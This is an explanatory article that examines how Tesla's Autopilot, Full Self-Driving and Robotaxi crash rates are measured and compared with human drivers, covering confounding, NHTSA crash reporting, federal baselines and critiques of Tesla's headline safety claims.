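# How often Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving crash compared with human drivers, and what videos of their failures can show

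## Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and what a crash rate measures

Tesla sells software that steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision, and since June 2025 it has also run a taxi service on closely related software. Tesla reports that its cars crash several times less often with the software on than the average American car does. Critics point to videos of Teslas making alarming mistakes and to the crash reports that companies must file with the government. Tesla and its critics are often discussing different products, or different questions about the same product.

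### The products and where they stand

Autopilot is the oldest of Tesla's systems and does the least. It combines cruise control that matches the speed of surrounding traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car within a marked lane. Tesla tells British owners to use Autosteer on motorways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, and to keep their hands on the wheel throughout.

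Tesla has withdrawn Autopilot from sale in North America but not in Britain. On January 22, 2026 it stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada, according to the trade outlet CBT News, which left buyers with only cruise control unless they paid for a monthly subscription. Insurance Journal, in *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026), treated this as the end of the product. Electrek (2026) reported the same cut for Dutch orders in May. In November 2026 Tesla still offered Autopilot as standard on every new car in Britain. The North American change applied only to new cars. Older cars keep the feature, so Autopilot miles and crashes will continue to appear in the data for years.

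Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more than Autopilot. It changes lanes, takes exits, obeys traffic lights, and handles roundabouts and turns at junctions on most roads, not only highways, while a human watches and stands ready to take over. Tesla sold it from 2016 as "Full Self-Driving Capability" and added the word "Supervised" in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping through your commute*. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found in December 2025 that Tesla had used both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in its marketing. By February 2026 Tesla had dropped "Autopilot" from its advertising in California, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

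Drivers can use FSD (Supervised) in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and also in China, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, according to Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, a file of safety evidence that the company compiled for European regulators. Parts of Europe have joined since. The Netherlands gave preliminary approval in April 2026, and Herger (2026), in *Italy Becomes the 12th European Country to Approve Tesla’s FSD*, put the count at twelve countries in late November; a vote on the whole European Union could come on December 15, as reported in Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). European buyers now meet the system under the name Tesla Assisted Driving, as the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, points out in ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). (The "Tesla Assisted Driving Basic" on Tesla's British website is a lesser package of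 lane-changing and parking aids.)

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that issued the first European approval, states that the European and American versions differ in software and functions and are not comparable one to one. An American crash rate is therefore weaker evidence about cars in Europe than about cars in the United States.

Robotaxi, Tesla's ride service, opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and began carrying some passengers without them in January 2026, according to The Next Web. On September 3, 2026, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or conventional mirrors. The date comes from *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a file of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. By mid-November the service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida as well as the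 San Francisco Bay Area, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Only Austin and Dallas had Cybercabs, and the other cities had Tesla's Model Y. Not all Robotaxis are driverless, because California's rules mean the Bay Area cars still carry supervising drivers.

Tesla's autonomous fleet has grown fast from a very small base. Texas had 420 Tesla autonomous vehicles registered at the start of September, including 45 Cybercabs (Xinhua, *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin*, 2026). Three months later, a crowd-sourced tracker put the fleet across all states above 1,300 (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Private buyers may soon own driverless Teslas too. Tesla began taking their orders for the Cybercab on November 13 and promised deliveries in December (Klender, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990,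 slated for December deliveries*, 2026).

### Level 2 and Level 4

Engineers and regulators classify these products on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5, set by the standards body SAE International. Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) are both Level 2. A Robotaxi with nobody at the controls operates at Level 4.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed. The driver must watch the road, notice hazards the system has missed, such as a cyclist or a stalled lorry, decide whether the system should be on at all, and take over at once when it goes wrong. The driver remains responsible the whole time. Tesla's driver-monitoring system gives an inattentive driver escalating warnings and finally slows the car to a stop. RDW's rules for the Dutch version let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep their eyes on the road and their hands free to grab the wheel.

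At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped area or a range of weather, and must bring the car to safety by itself if it reaches those limits. A passenger in a Cybercab has no duty to watch the road and cannot steer, but can press a stop button that makes the car pull over when it can do so safely. State law and the courts, rather than the SAE levels, determine who pays after a crash.

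In the passages that Tesla quotes from the standard, a system's level "expresses the design intention for the feature" and does not rank it by merit or sophistication. The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 is who has to catch a mistake. A driverless shuttle that follows a fixed loop at walking pace is Level 4, while a system that can cross a continent is Level 2 if its maker requires someone to watch it. Systems that share a codebase can also have different levels, as Tesla's FSD (Supervised) and robotaxi software do.

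A Level 2 crash rate measures the software and its human supervisor together. A Level 4 car is designed to drive itself, but a company may still put a safety monitor in it, an employee who can step in. Miles driven with a monitor also have a human safeguard.

### Crash rates, baselines and confounding

A crash count means little without the exposure, which is the amount of driving in which crashes could have happened, usually measured in miles. The crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure. In its publicity, Tesla prefers the inverse, miles per crash. To judge a system, we divide its crash rate by that of a group of human drivers, called the human baseline. A rate ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.5 means the system has half as many crashes per mile.

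The calculation can mislead. Suppose a carmaker sells a system that has no effect on safety. Its customers crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles in cities, whether the system is on or off. They use it mostly on highways because they find it pleasant there and tiresome in cities.

| | Highway miles (crashes) | City miles (crashes) | All miles (crashes) | Crashes per million miles |
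|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 80 million (80) | 20 million (80) | 100 million (160) | 1.6 |
| System off | 40 million (40) | 60 million (240) | 100 million (280) | 2.8 |

The rate ratio is 1.6 divided by 2.8, or 0.57. The carmaker can truthfully advertise 43% fewer crashes per mile, or 625,000 miles between crashes instead of 357,000, even though the system does nothing. The comparison is confounded because the two groups of miles also differ in the kind of road, and the effect of the road looks like an effect of the system. On highways alone or city streets alone, the ratio is exactly 1.

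Confounding can also make a system look worse than it is. Suppose the same carmaker runs a robotaxi that drives only in the city and crashes four times per million miles, exactly as often as people do there. The robotaxi would appear to crash 43% more often than humans if its rate were compared with the 2.8 crashes per million miles that the carmaker's customers have in ordinary mixed driving.

As in the invented example, highways make up a larger share of real Tesla customers' FSD miles than of their manual miles, though the gap is smaller. According to Tesla, highways accounted for 63% of the miles driven on FSD (Supervised) in North America in 2025, and 46% of the miles driven by hand in Teslas with modern safety features. With the invented crash rates above, that gap alone would produce a ratio of about 0.8. The actual distortion depends on how much safer highways are per mile and on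 which crashes are counted.

The choice of baseline can matter even more than the mix of roads. Tesla compares FSD (Supervised) with two groups of its own cars under manual control: those with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and those without, mostly early Model S and Model X cars. On arterial roads, the main through-routes below highway class, the ratio for major collisions is 0.31 against the better-equipped cars and 0.10 against the others. A major collision is one in which an airbag or other non-reversible restraint deploys. Both ratios use the same FSD (Supervised) miles and crashes, so the reduction is 69% or 90% depending only on the baseline.

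### Three different questions

Public claims about Tesla's safety tend to run together three things that one might want to know:

1. Does a Tesla crash less with the system on than with it off?
2. Do owners who have the system crash less overall, counting all their driving?
3. Would the software alone crash less than a person?

Tesla's sales page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, moves from one claim to a broader one within two sentences. Tesla first writes that cars with the system engaged have fewer collisions than cars without it. It then writes that the system "keeps you safer" and cites a sevenfold reduction, which a buyer will hear as a promise about all their driving. Critics make similar jumps. The Next Web compared Tesla's figure for supervised private cars directly with a crash rate for the Austin robotaxis, though it also warned that supervised and unsupervised driving are not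 comparable.

Comparing crash rates with the system on and off requires crash counts and mileage for the same cars in both modes, broken down by road, weather, hour and driver. A trial that randomly assigned when the system was available would be better still. Tesla's Article 39 data meet part of this requirement because the company splits them by road class. But Tesla concedes that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it calls the results observational associations, not causal estimates. These omissions matter because drivers choose when to engage the system. If a driver switches it off whenever the rain gets heavy, the hardest miles, and any crashes during them, are counted as driving with the system off.

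Answering the question about owners requires comparing all the crashes and miles of people who have the system, whether it was on or off, with those of similar people in similar cars without it. Insurance claims are a natural source. The invented carmaker shows why the answer can differ from the on/off ratio. Its customers had 440 crashes in 200 million miles, or 2.2 per million, the same rate they would have had without the system, even though the on/off ratio was 0.57. With a real system, the answer could differ from the on/off ratio in either direction. Drivers might arrive fresher after a long highway stretch and do better in town, or they might grow careless. The European Transport Safety Council has urged governments to be cautious because drivers may rely on the system too much.

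Measuring how often the software would crash on its own requires data from cars in which nobody could step in, compared with people driving the same streets at the same hours. Tesla says that full autonomy will depend on reliability far beyond that of human drivers, shown over billions of miles. Its customers passed 10 billion miles on FSD in May 2026, but drivers were supervising, and no number of supervised miles can measure the software alone by themselves. Tesla argues that judging FSD (Supervised) only on how well it executes manoeuvres would misrepresent the design, which is a reasonable defence of a Level 2 product. But Tesla also lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates, so those rates cannot show how the software would perform with the driver's seat empty.

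Such evidence can come from the driverless part of Robotaxi, but there is still little of it. Tesla announced on December 2, 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi company, had passed 200 million by August. Kothari noted that Tesla did not make clear whether its total includes rides with a supervisor aboard or testing before paid service began.

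## Which crashes each source counts

A crash rate depends on what counts as a crash, and each source has its own rule. Tesla counts crashes that its cars detect and transmit to the company. NHTSA collects reports that manufacturers must file when a crash meets certain conditions. Figures for ordinary drivers come mostly from police reports. A crash can therefore appear in all, some, or none of these sources.

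### Tesla's telemetry

Tesla takes its two thresholds from the federal rules for event data recorders, the devices that save a few seconds of a car's data around a crash. Those rules, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), define an event as a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or the deployment of a restraint that can fire only once. Tesla counts a crash as major if such a restraint deploys and as minor if it meets only the speed-change threshold, regardless of who was at fault.

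NHTSA set the speed-change threshold to define when a recorder must save data, and it is a poor measure of harm. A car that loses 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds decelerates at an average of about 1.5 g. Emergency braking on a dry road reaches about 1 g, so a car cannot reach the threshold by braking alone. A long scrape along a parked car can also stay below it, because the car loses speed gradually.

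A collision with a pedestrian can also go uncounted. If a 1,900 kg car travelling at 50 km/h strikes a 75 kg person, conservation of momentum implies that the car slows by only about 2 km/h. Emergency braking during the same 150 milliseconds would slow it by roughly another 5 km/h, for a total still below 8 km/h. A crash that kills someone can therefore fall outside both of Tesla's categories unless an airbag or other restraint fires. Tesla comes close to acknowledging this when it explains that it does not use federal data on fatal crashes as its baseline because they include "certain non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types".

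Tesla attributes a crash to FSD (Supervised) if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, according to the news article *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Without such a rule, a crash would count as manual driving whenever the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated-vehicle safety, objects in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to react to an unexpected danger. A crash six seconds after a takeover is presumably counted among the manual crashes that Tesla compares with FSD crashes. Each such crash barely raises the manual rate, but its omission lowers the FSD rate more, because Tesla recorded about 25 billion manual miles in its better-equipped North American cars in 2025, against 1.9 billion on FSD.

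Tesla doesn't receive data on some crashes. It acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile reception or damage to a car's communication hardware can stop it from capturing an event, according to a letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey (2026). Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it had received no data because the damage was so severe. The most violent crashes are probably the most likely to be missing from Tesla's data.

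If Tesla receives no data from one in ten severe crashes, both with FSD on and with it off, the ratio between the two crash rates does not change. Missing crashes would bias that ratio only if they were more common in one mode than in the other, and Tesla has not published figures that show whether they are. In a comparison with federal data, the same loss would make Tesla's rate of severe crashes look 10% lower than it is, because federal data come from police reports, which do not depend on a car's modem.

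Koopman also questions whether Tesla reports everything it does receive. In November 2025 he wrote that NHTSA was investigating the company over missing reports of severe crashes. He pointed to the Benavides case, a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which Tesla said it did not have a crash report that the car had sent.

Tesla's telemetry also leaves out crashes below the airbag threshold on its older cars without active safety features, so Tesla can compare minor collisions only with those in its newer cars. Airbag sensors don't detect whether anyone died, and Tesla publishes no separate rate for deaths or injuries.

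### The Standing General Order

NHTSA has its own count. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems or automated driving systems, which are Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version and took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in the United States in which the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The crash must also meet one of these conditions:

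| What happened | Level 2 system, such as FSD (Supervised) | Automated driving system, such as a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Tow-away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
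| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report if the car crashed alone or struck something |

The airbag can be in any vehicle involved. If a pickup truck runs into the back of a Tesla on FSD and only the truck's airbag deploys, Tesla must file a report, even though the Tesla's telemetry would show a minor collision at most. The order also covers a car that contributes to a crash without touching anything, for example by braking so suddenly that the two cars behind it collide.

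Before the 2025 amendment, a tow-away alone was enough to trigger a Level 2 report. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* called the removal of this trigger the most notable change. Counts of Tesla's reports from before and after June 2025 are therefore not comparable. If Tesla's reports had fallen that summer, the new rule could have explained the fall without any improvement in the software.

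NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, gives two reasons for the 30-second window. Handing control between system and driver takes time, and drivers can be confused about which of them is driving. NHTSA also wants its figures to stay comparable with earlier years. The window can include crashes that have little to do with the system. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds and more than 900 metres in thirty, far enough to leave a motorway and reach the first junction. NHTSA also counts the system as "engaged" if the driver tried to switch it on and the car rejected the attempt.

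A wide window makes sense for an agency looking for defects, because the agency can discard irrelevant reports later. But 30 seconds is probably too long for measuring how often FSD crashes, and five may be too short. Tesla must already identify airbag crashes in the 30-second window to report them to NHTSA, so it could publish its rates using both windows.

The number of reports is a poor guide to which company's system is safest, because companies differ greatly in how they learn of crashes. The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash from any source, not from the crash itself. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may know within minutes, while another may hear only if the owner complains, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The agency warns that a company with better telemetry may report more crashes for that reason alone.

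Tesla's critics often cite its share of all Level 2 reports, which Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, puts at about 85%, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert accepts that Teslas probably drive more miles on driver assistance than any other manufacturer's cars, so this share does not by itself indicate a problem. Tesla's telemetry raises the share further.

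NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year from the whole industry, which it says is consistent with what it has received under the new rules. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Lambert's figure for Tesla if his covers all the years since 2021. One crash can produce several reports, because companies send updates and two companies may each report the same crash, so anyone counting crashes has to remove the duplicates first. NHTSA gives matching reports a shared incident number, but the match can fail when a field such as the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong.

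First reports are also often incomplete. Companies must file before they have verified what happened, and NHTSA expects about 9% of Level 2 reports to need a later update. A company that hears nothing more has no duty to find out whether an injured person later died.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields in their crash reports confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. According to Lambert, Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. NHTSA's investigators can read the full text, but the public cannot learn from these files whether a Tesla was on Autopilot or FSD, or whether it hit the other vehicle or the other vehicle hit it.

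Finally, the files contain no mileage. Companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the order's data alone. NHTSA declined to add mileage in its May 2026 notice, and two senators pressed it on the matter the following month. The agency said the order was meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies. It can still demand mileage in an investigation.

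### Crashes by ordinary drivers

The human side of the comparison usually comes from one of three NHTSA databases, each covering a different slice of American crashes.

The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) is the broadest source. NHTSA uses its sample of police-reported crashes to estimate national totals. According to Tesla, about 72% of these crashes in 2023 caused only property damage. The Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) samples only police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) counts every fatal crash nationwide.

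All three rely on people reporting crashes to the police, and people often don't report minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported, according to a 2023 report by Blincoe and colleagues that Tesla cites. To correct for this, we divide the number of reported crashes of each type by the share that people report. Of every 1,000 crashes in CRSS, about 717 caused only property damage, and dividing by 0.40 gives about 1,790. The other 283, nearly all of them injury crashes, become about 420 when divided by 0.68. That makes the true total about 2,200, more than twice the number in police files.

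Comparing an automated system's crash reports with raw police data can make the system look worse than it is. A robotaxi company, for example, must report nearly every collision its cars cause, including ones that no human driver would call the police about.

But the correction can also mislead in the other direction if it is used for the wrong kind of crash. It applies to all injury crashes and all property-damage crashes, and people are surely more likely to report a crash that sets off an airbag than one that dents a bumper. Multiplying the human rate of airbag crashes by 2.2 would greatly exaggerate how often people have them, which would make Tesla look too safe by comparison.

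### Three crashes traced through the sources

Suppose three crashes happen this year to Teslas on public roads in the United States.

1. A Tesla on FSD scrapes a parked car at walking pace. Its speed changes by 2 km/h, the repair costs $1,500, and the owners settle it without calling the police.
2. A Tesla on FSD hits another car at a junction. Its speed changes by 12 km/h and a wheel breaks. No airbag fires and nobody goes to hospital, but the police attend and a truck tows the Tesla away.
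3. A driver takes over from FSD as traffic slows and, eight seconds later, hits the car in front. The Tesla's airbags fire, the police attend, and a truck tows the car away. Everyone survives.

| Source | Scrape | Tow-away without airbags | Airbag crash eight seconds after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's telemetry | No record | Minor collision on FSD | Major collision in manual driving |
| Standing General Order, Level 2 | No report | No report (required before June 2025) | Report within five days |
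| Standing General Order, if the car were a robotaxi | Monthly report | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| CRSS | Not covered | Eligible for the sample | Eligible for the sample |
| CISS | Not covered | Eligible for the sample | Eligible for the sample |
| FARS | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The third crash counts as an FSD or Autopilot crash in NHTSA's files but as human driving in Tesla's figures, because the two use different windows. Either label could be wrong: Tesla's if FSD had been following too closely and left the driver unable to avoid the crash, or NHTSA's if the driver took over in good time and then looked at a phone.

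The tow-away would count as a crash in CISS but not as a major collision in Tesla's data, and this mismatch affects Tesla's headline comparison with the average American driver. The scrape leaves a public record only if the car is a robotaxi, so a robotaxi fleet can have many more reports per car than privately owned Teslas without driving worse.

### Fatal crashes and the meaning of "engaged"

The number of deaths with Autopilot or FSD engaged is uncertain, even though fatal crashes are the hardest to miss. Two websites with similar names keep tallies, mainly from news reports. By late October 2026, Tesla Death listed 795 deaths in crashes involving Teslas, including 104 under Autopilot and 6 under FSD. As of November 2025, *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, from the older site, Tesla Deaths, listed 772 deaths and linked 65 of them to Autopilot, including 2 that involved FSD.

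New crashes alone cannot explain the difference, because the later tally has only 23 more deaths in total but at least 39 more involving Autopilot or FSD. The sites must be applying different standards, or the newer one has added evidence about older crashes. Tesla Deaths shows more clearly how strong its evidence is, with separate columns for cases where someone claimed that Autopilot was on, cases in reports to NHTSA, and cases it considers verified. Both sites include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

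The split between Autopilot and FSD is even less reliable. Tesla Death applies the label "Autopilot" to an August 2026 crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla crossed a median and killed a man, although its description lists "Autopilot/FSD" as engaged. The count of 6 deaths under FSD is therefore not reliable, because some deaths labeled "Autopilot" may have involved FSD. Tesla's redaction of the software version makes it hard to tell which ones did.

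In an investigation for Electrek, Lambert starts with Tesla's redacted reports and looks for the matching crashes in the local press. The reports still give the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed before the crash and time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Lambert converts the time to local time and checks it, the place, the vehicle and the death against the police account. A match on all of these is fairly strong evidence that the two records describe the same crash. This method can find only crashes that reporters covered, so its count is a minimum.

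One match was a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, where a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla's data confirm driver assistance was engaged. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further cases from an ongoing investigation of the federal records.

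None of this establishes that the system caused the deaths. "Engaged" can mean that the driver had switched the system off 25 seconds earlier, or that another car hit a Tesla that was driving normally. Even when the system was in control, its part in the crash may be unclear. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in which Teslas had been standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped. A car might stop there because the software detected an obstacle that did not exist, or because the driver had ignored repeated warnings, in which case the system was doing what Tesla designed it to do, however dangerous the result.

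The stop-sign crash looks more like a failure of the system, but how to interpret it depends on whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot. If it was using FSD, it failed at a task the product is meant to perform. If it was using Autopilot, which is not meant for roads with cross-traffic, the driver was relying on it for something it was not designed to do, though it would still be unclear why Tesla lets drivers turn it on there. In either case, the driver should have braked, and a court could find that the driver and Tesla share the blame.

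A tally of deaths also leaves out the crashes the system prevented, so without mileage and a human baseline it cannot show whether the system has increased deaths overall. Individual cases are more useful for finding defects, such as a tendency to run stop signs, which can be worth fixing whatever the overall crash rate.

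## Tesla's headline comparison with the average American driver

Tesla has compared its driver-assistance systems with the average American driver since October 2018. It has usually advertised a sixfold to tenfold advantage, but it has changed both the systems it counts and the national average it compares them with.

### From the Autopilot reports to FSD

For the third quarter of 2018, Tesla reported one crash per 3.35 million miles on Autopilot and a national average of one per 481,000 miles, a ratio of about 7, according to InsideEVs. The ratio was 6.6 in mid-2019, according to CleanTechnica's *Teslas With Autopilot On Go 6.6× Further Than US Average Before Crashing* (2019). For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, according to the method statement in InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*.

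By early 2025 the Autopilot figure had risen to 7.44 million miles per crash. The national average had also risen, and Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) puts it at 702,000 miles per crash, based on federal data from 2023. Americans probably didn't start driving 46% farther between crashes in so short a time, so Tesla had presumably switched to a narrower class of crashes in the federal data. The switch reduced Tesla's lead, which would have been about thirteenfold in late 2025 against the old average.

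The claim that FSD is "10 times safer" dates from July 2025, when Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. Tesla reported one crash per 6.69 million miles for the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026), which is 9.5 times as far between crashes as the national average. But that figure included miles driven on Autopilot, Tesla's older system, which were easier and mostly on highways, so it didn't measure the safety of FSD alone. Electrek (2025) objected that month to the highway bias, and also that Tesla counted only crashes in which airbags deployed and compared its newer cars with the whole American fleet.

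Tesla had previously published a separate, less favorable figure for FSD. According to The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023), Tesla reported 0.31 crashes per million miles on FSD away from highways, about a fifth of the 1.53 for the average American vehicle.

In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot from the comparison. It reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles on FSD, or one per 5.11 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). The national average was then one per 698,781 miles, so FSD covered 7.3 times as many miles per major collision. Musk presented the same result to shareholders as "85% less crashes".

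Tesla updated the figures three months later. The counts below come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The last column is each group's miles per collision divided by the national average.

| Group | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per collision | Multiple of US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | 8.0 |
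| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 3.3 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 1.3 |
| "US average" | nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 1 |

By this method, someone who drives a modern Tesla and never turns on FSD is 3.3 times safer than the average driver. FSD accounts for a further factor of 2.4, and multiplying the two gives the headline figure of 8.

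The figures have changed little since. In July 2026 Tesla reported 5.5 million miles per major collision on FSD, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). In its annual Impact Report, Tesla put major collisions at one-eighth of the American average and minor ones at one-seventh, according to *特斯拉发布影响力报告* (于 and 云, 2026). *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, says Tesla was advertising "9x fewer major collisions" by late November.

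### Rebuilding the national average

Anyone can reproduce Tesla's baseline with one division. Tesla takes the miles that all vehicles travel in a year from the Federal Highway Administration. It divides them by the number of vehicles in the tow-away crashes that CISS covers. For 2024, NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) estimates that number at 4,989,713:

3.3 trillion miles ÷ 4.99 million vehicles ≈ 661,000 miles

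Tesla is right to count vehicles rather than crashes. When two cars collide, the national mileage includes the miles of both, so both belong in the crash count. Dividing that mileage by the 2.8 million crashes would give about 1.2 million miles per crash, which would make the average driver look much too safe in this comparison.

The estimate comes from a sample of 5,094 crashes, and NHTSA gives it a standard error of about 283,000 vehicles. Sampling error alone therefore gives the baseline a 95% range of roughly 595,000 to 744,000 miles, and the February ratio a range of 7.1 to 8.9.

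Sampling error may also explain much of the apparent improvement that winter. The November baseline used the estimate for 2023, which NHTSA's *Overview of the 2023 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2024) gives as 4,646,404 vehicles. When Tesla switched to the 2024 estimate, the average driver's record looked worse, which accounts for about 60% of the rise from 7.3 to 8.0. But the two estimates differ by less than the standard error of their difference, so American drivers may not have become worse.

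The larger problem is that the baseline counts vehicles more broadly than Tesla counts its own. A Tesla is included only if an airbag or other single-use restraint deploys. NHTSA counts a vehicle towed for any reason, so a car that could still drive may qualify because its owner went to hospital or jail. The baseline also includes every other vehicle in the crash. In 2023, about 4.41 million passenger vehicles were in these crashes, but only 3.35 million drivers were in vehicles that were towed, so roughly a quarter of the cars in the baseline apparently were not towed.

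Two features of the baseline make the average driver look safer, which puts Tesla at a disadvantage. CISS leaves out crashes that nobody reported to the police, and the national mileage includes every lorry and motorcycle, although their crashes count only if a passenger vehicle was towed. Neither is likely to offset the difference between counting tows and counting airbag deployments, because people usually report crashes serious enough for a tow truck, and vehicles other than cars, vans and pickups account for only about 5% of the mileage.

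Tesla defends its choice by comparing the three federal databases. It considers most crashes in CRSS too mild to match an airbag deployment, and FARS too narrow. CISS lies between them and includes crashes whether or not anyone was hurt. This is a fair argument for choosing CISS, but it does not explain why Tesla used every vehicle in it when the database records whether airbags deployed.

### The scaled figures for minor collisions and highways

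Tesla also publishes a "US average" for minor collisions and separate averages for highways and other roads. It calculated these from the behaviour of its own cars, because no federal database uses Tesla's categories.

Tesla estimates the minor-collision rate for all American vehicles by assuming that they have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as Teslas driven by hand. In the July 2026 figures, those Teslas had a minor collision every 717,000 miles and a major one every 2.2 million, a ratio of about three to one. Applying that ratio to the American rate of one major collision per 660,000 miles gives one minor collision per 215,000 miles or so. FSD had a minor collision every 1.6 million miles, which yields the advertised sevenfold advantage.

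The errors in the major-collision baseline also affect this calculation. FSD has 2.2 times fewer minor collisions than hand-driven Teslas. The rest of the sevenfold advantage is the factor of 3.3 from the earlier table, in which Tesla compared airbag crashes with tow-aways. The claim about minor collisions is therefore not separate evidence that FSD beats the average driver.

Nobody measured these averages. The news article *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* attributed a figure of around 178,000 miles between minor collisions away from highways to NHTSA, but the figure is Tesla's.

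Tesla argues that its hand-driven fleet is representative enough for this purpose. The fleet has more than three million cars across every US state, and they cover over 30 billion miles a year. A fleet this large gives precise proportions of major and minor collisions, but those proportions can still differ from other fleets'. Automatic emergency braking, for instance, may turn some major collisions into minor ones and prevent some minor ones entirely, so cars without it could have a different mix.

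For highways, Tesla divided the crash rate of its manually driven cars on each type of road by their overall crash rate, then applied those ratios to the national average. This method produced the following results in the November 2025 report.

| | FSD, miles per major collision | "US average" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 8.9 million | 1.5 million | 5.9 |
| Other roads | 2.9 million | 505,000 | 5.7 |
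| All roads | 5.1 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |

The ratio for all roads is higher than the ratio for either kind of road because of the same confounding as in the invented carmaker's example. Highways made up 64% of FSD miles in that report, but the figures for the average driver imply that highways made up only about 42% of that driver's miles. Using the same mix of roads for both would have reduced the headline ratio from 7.3 to just under 6, with the rest of Tesla's method unchanged.

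### The Reuters examination

For a Reuters examination of Tesla's safety statistics published in May 2026, 11 traffic-safety researchers reviewed the company's method. Ten said Tesla's report amounted to misleading marketing and was not a serious investigation. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, redid the comparison for Reuters and used airbag-deployment crashes for both Tesla drivers and the average American driver. The tenfold gap shrank to about threefold. Two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it.

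Benedetti's recalculation covered the older figures, which combined Autopilot and FSD. If the same correction applied to the FSD-only ratio of 8, that ratio would fall to about 2.7. This is only a rough guide, since nobody has published the equivalent calculation for FSD alone.

A threefold correction also implies that the average American vehicle travels about 2.1 million miles between airbag deployments. Modern Teslas driven manually travel 2.2 million miles between major collisions, so the correction almost eliminates their apparent 3.3-fold lead over the average driver. That is surprising, because these Teslas are fairly new cars with automatic braking.

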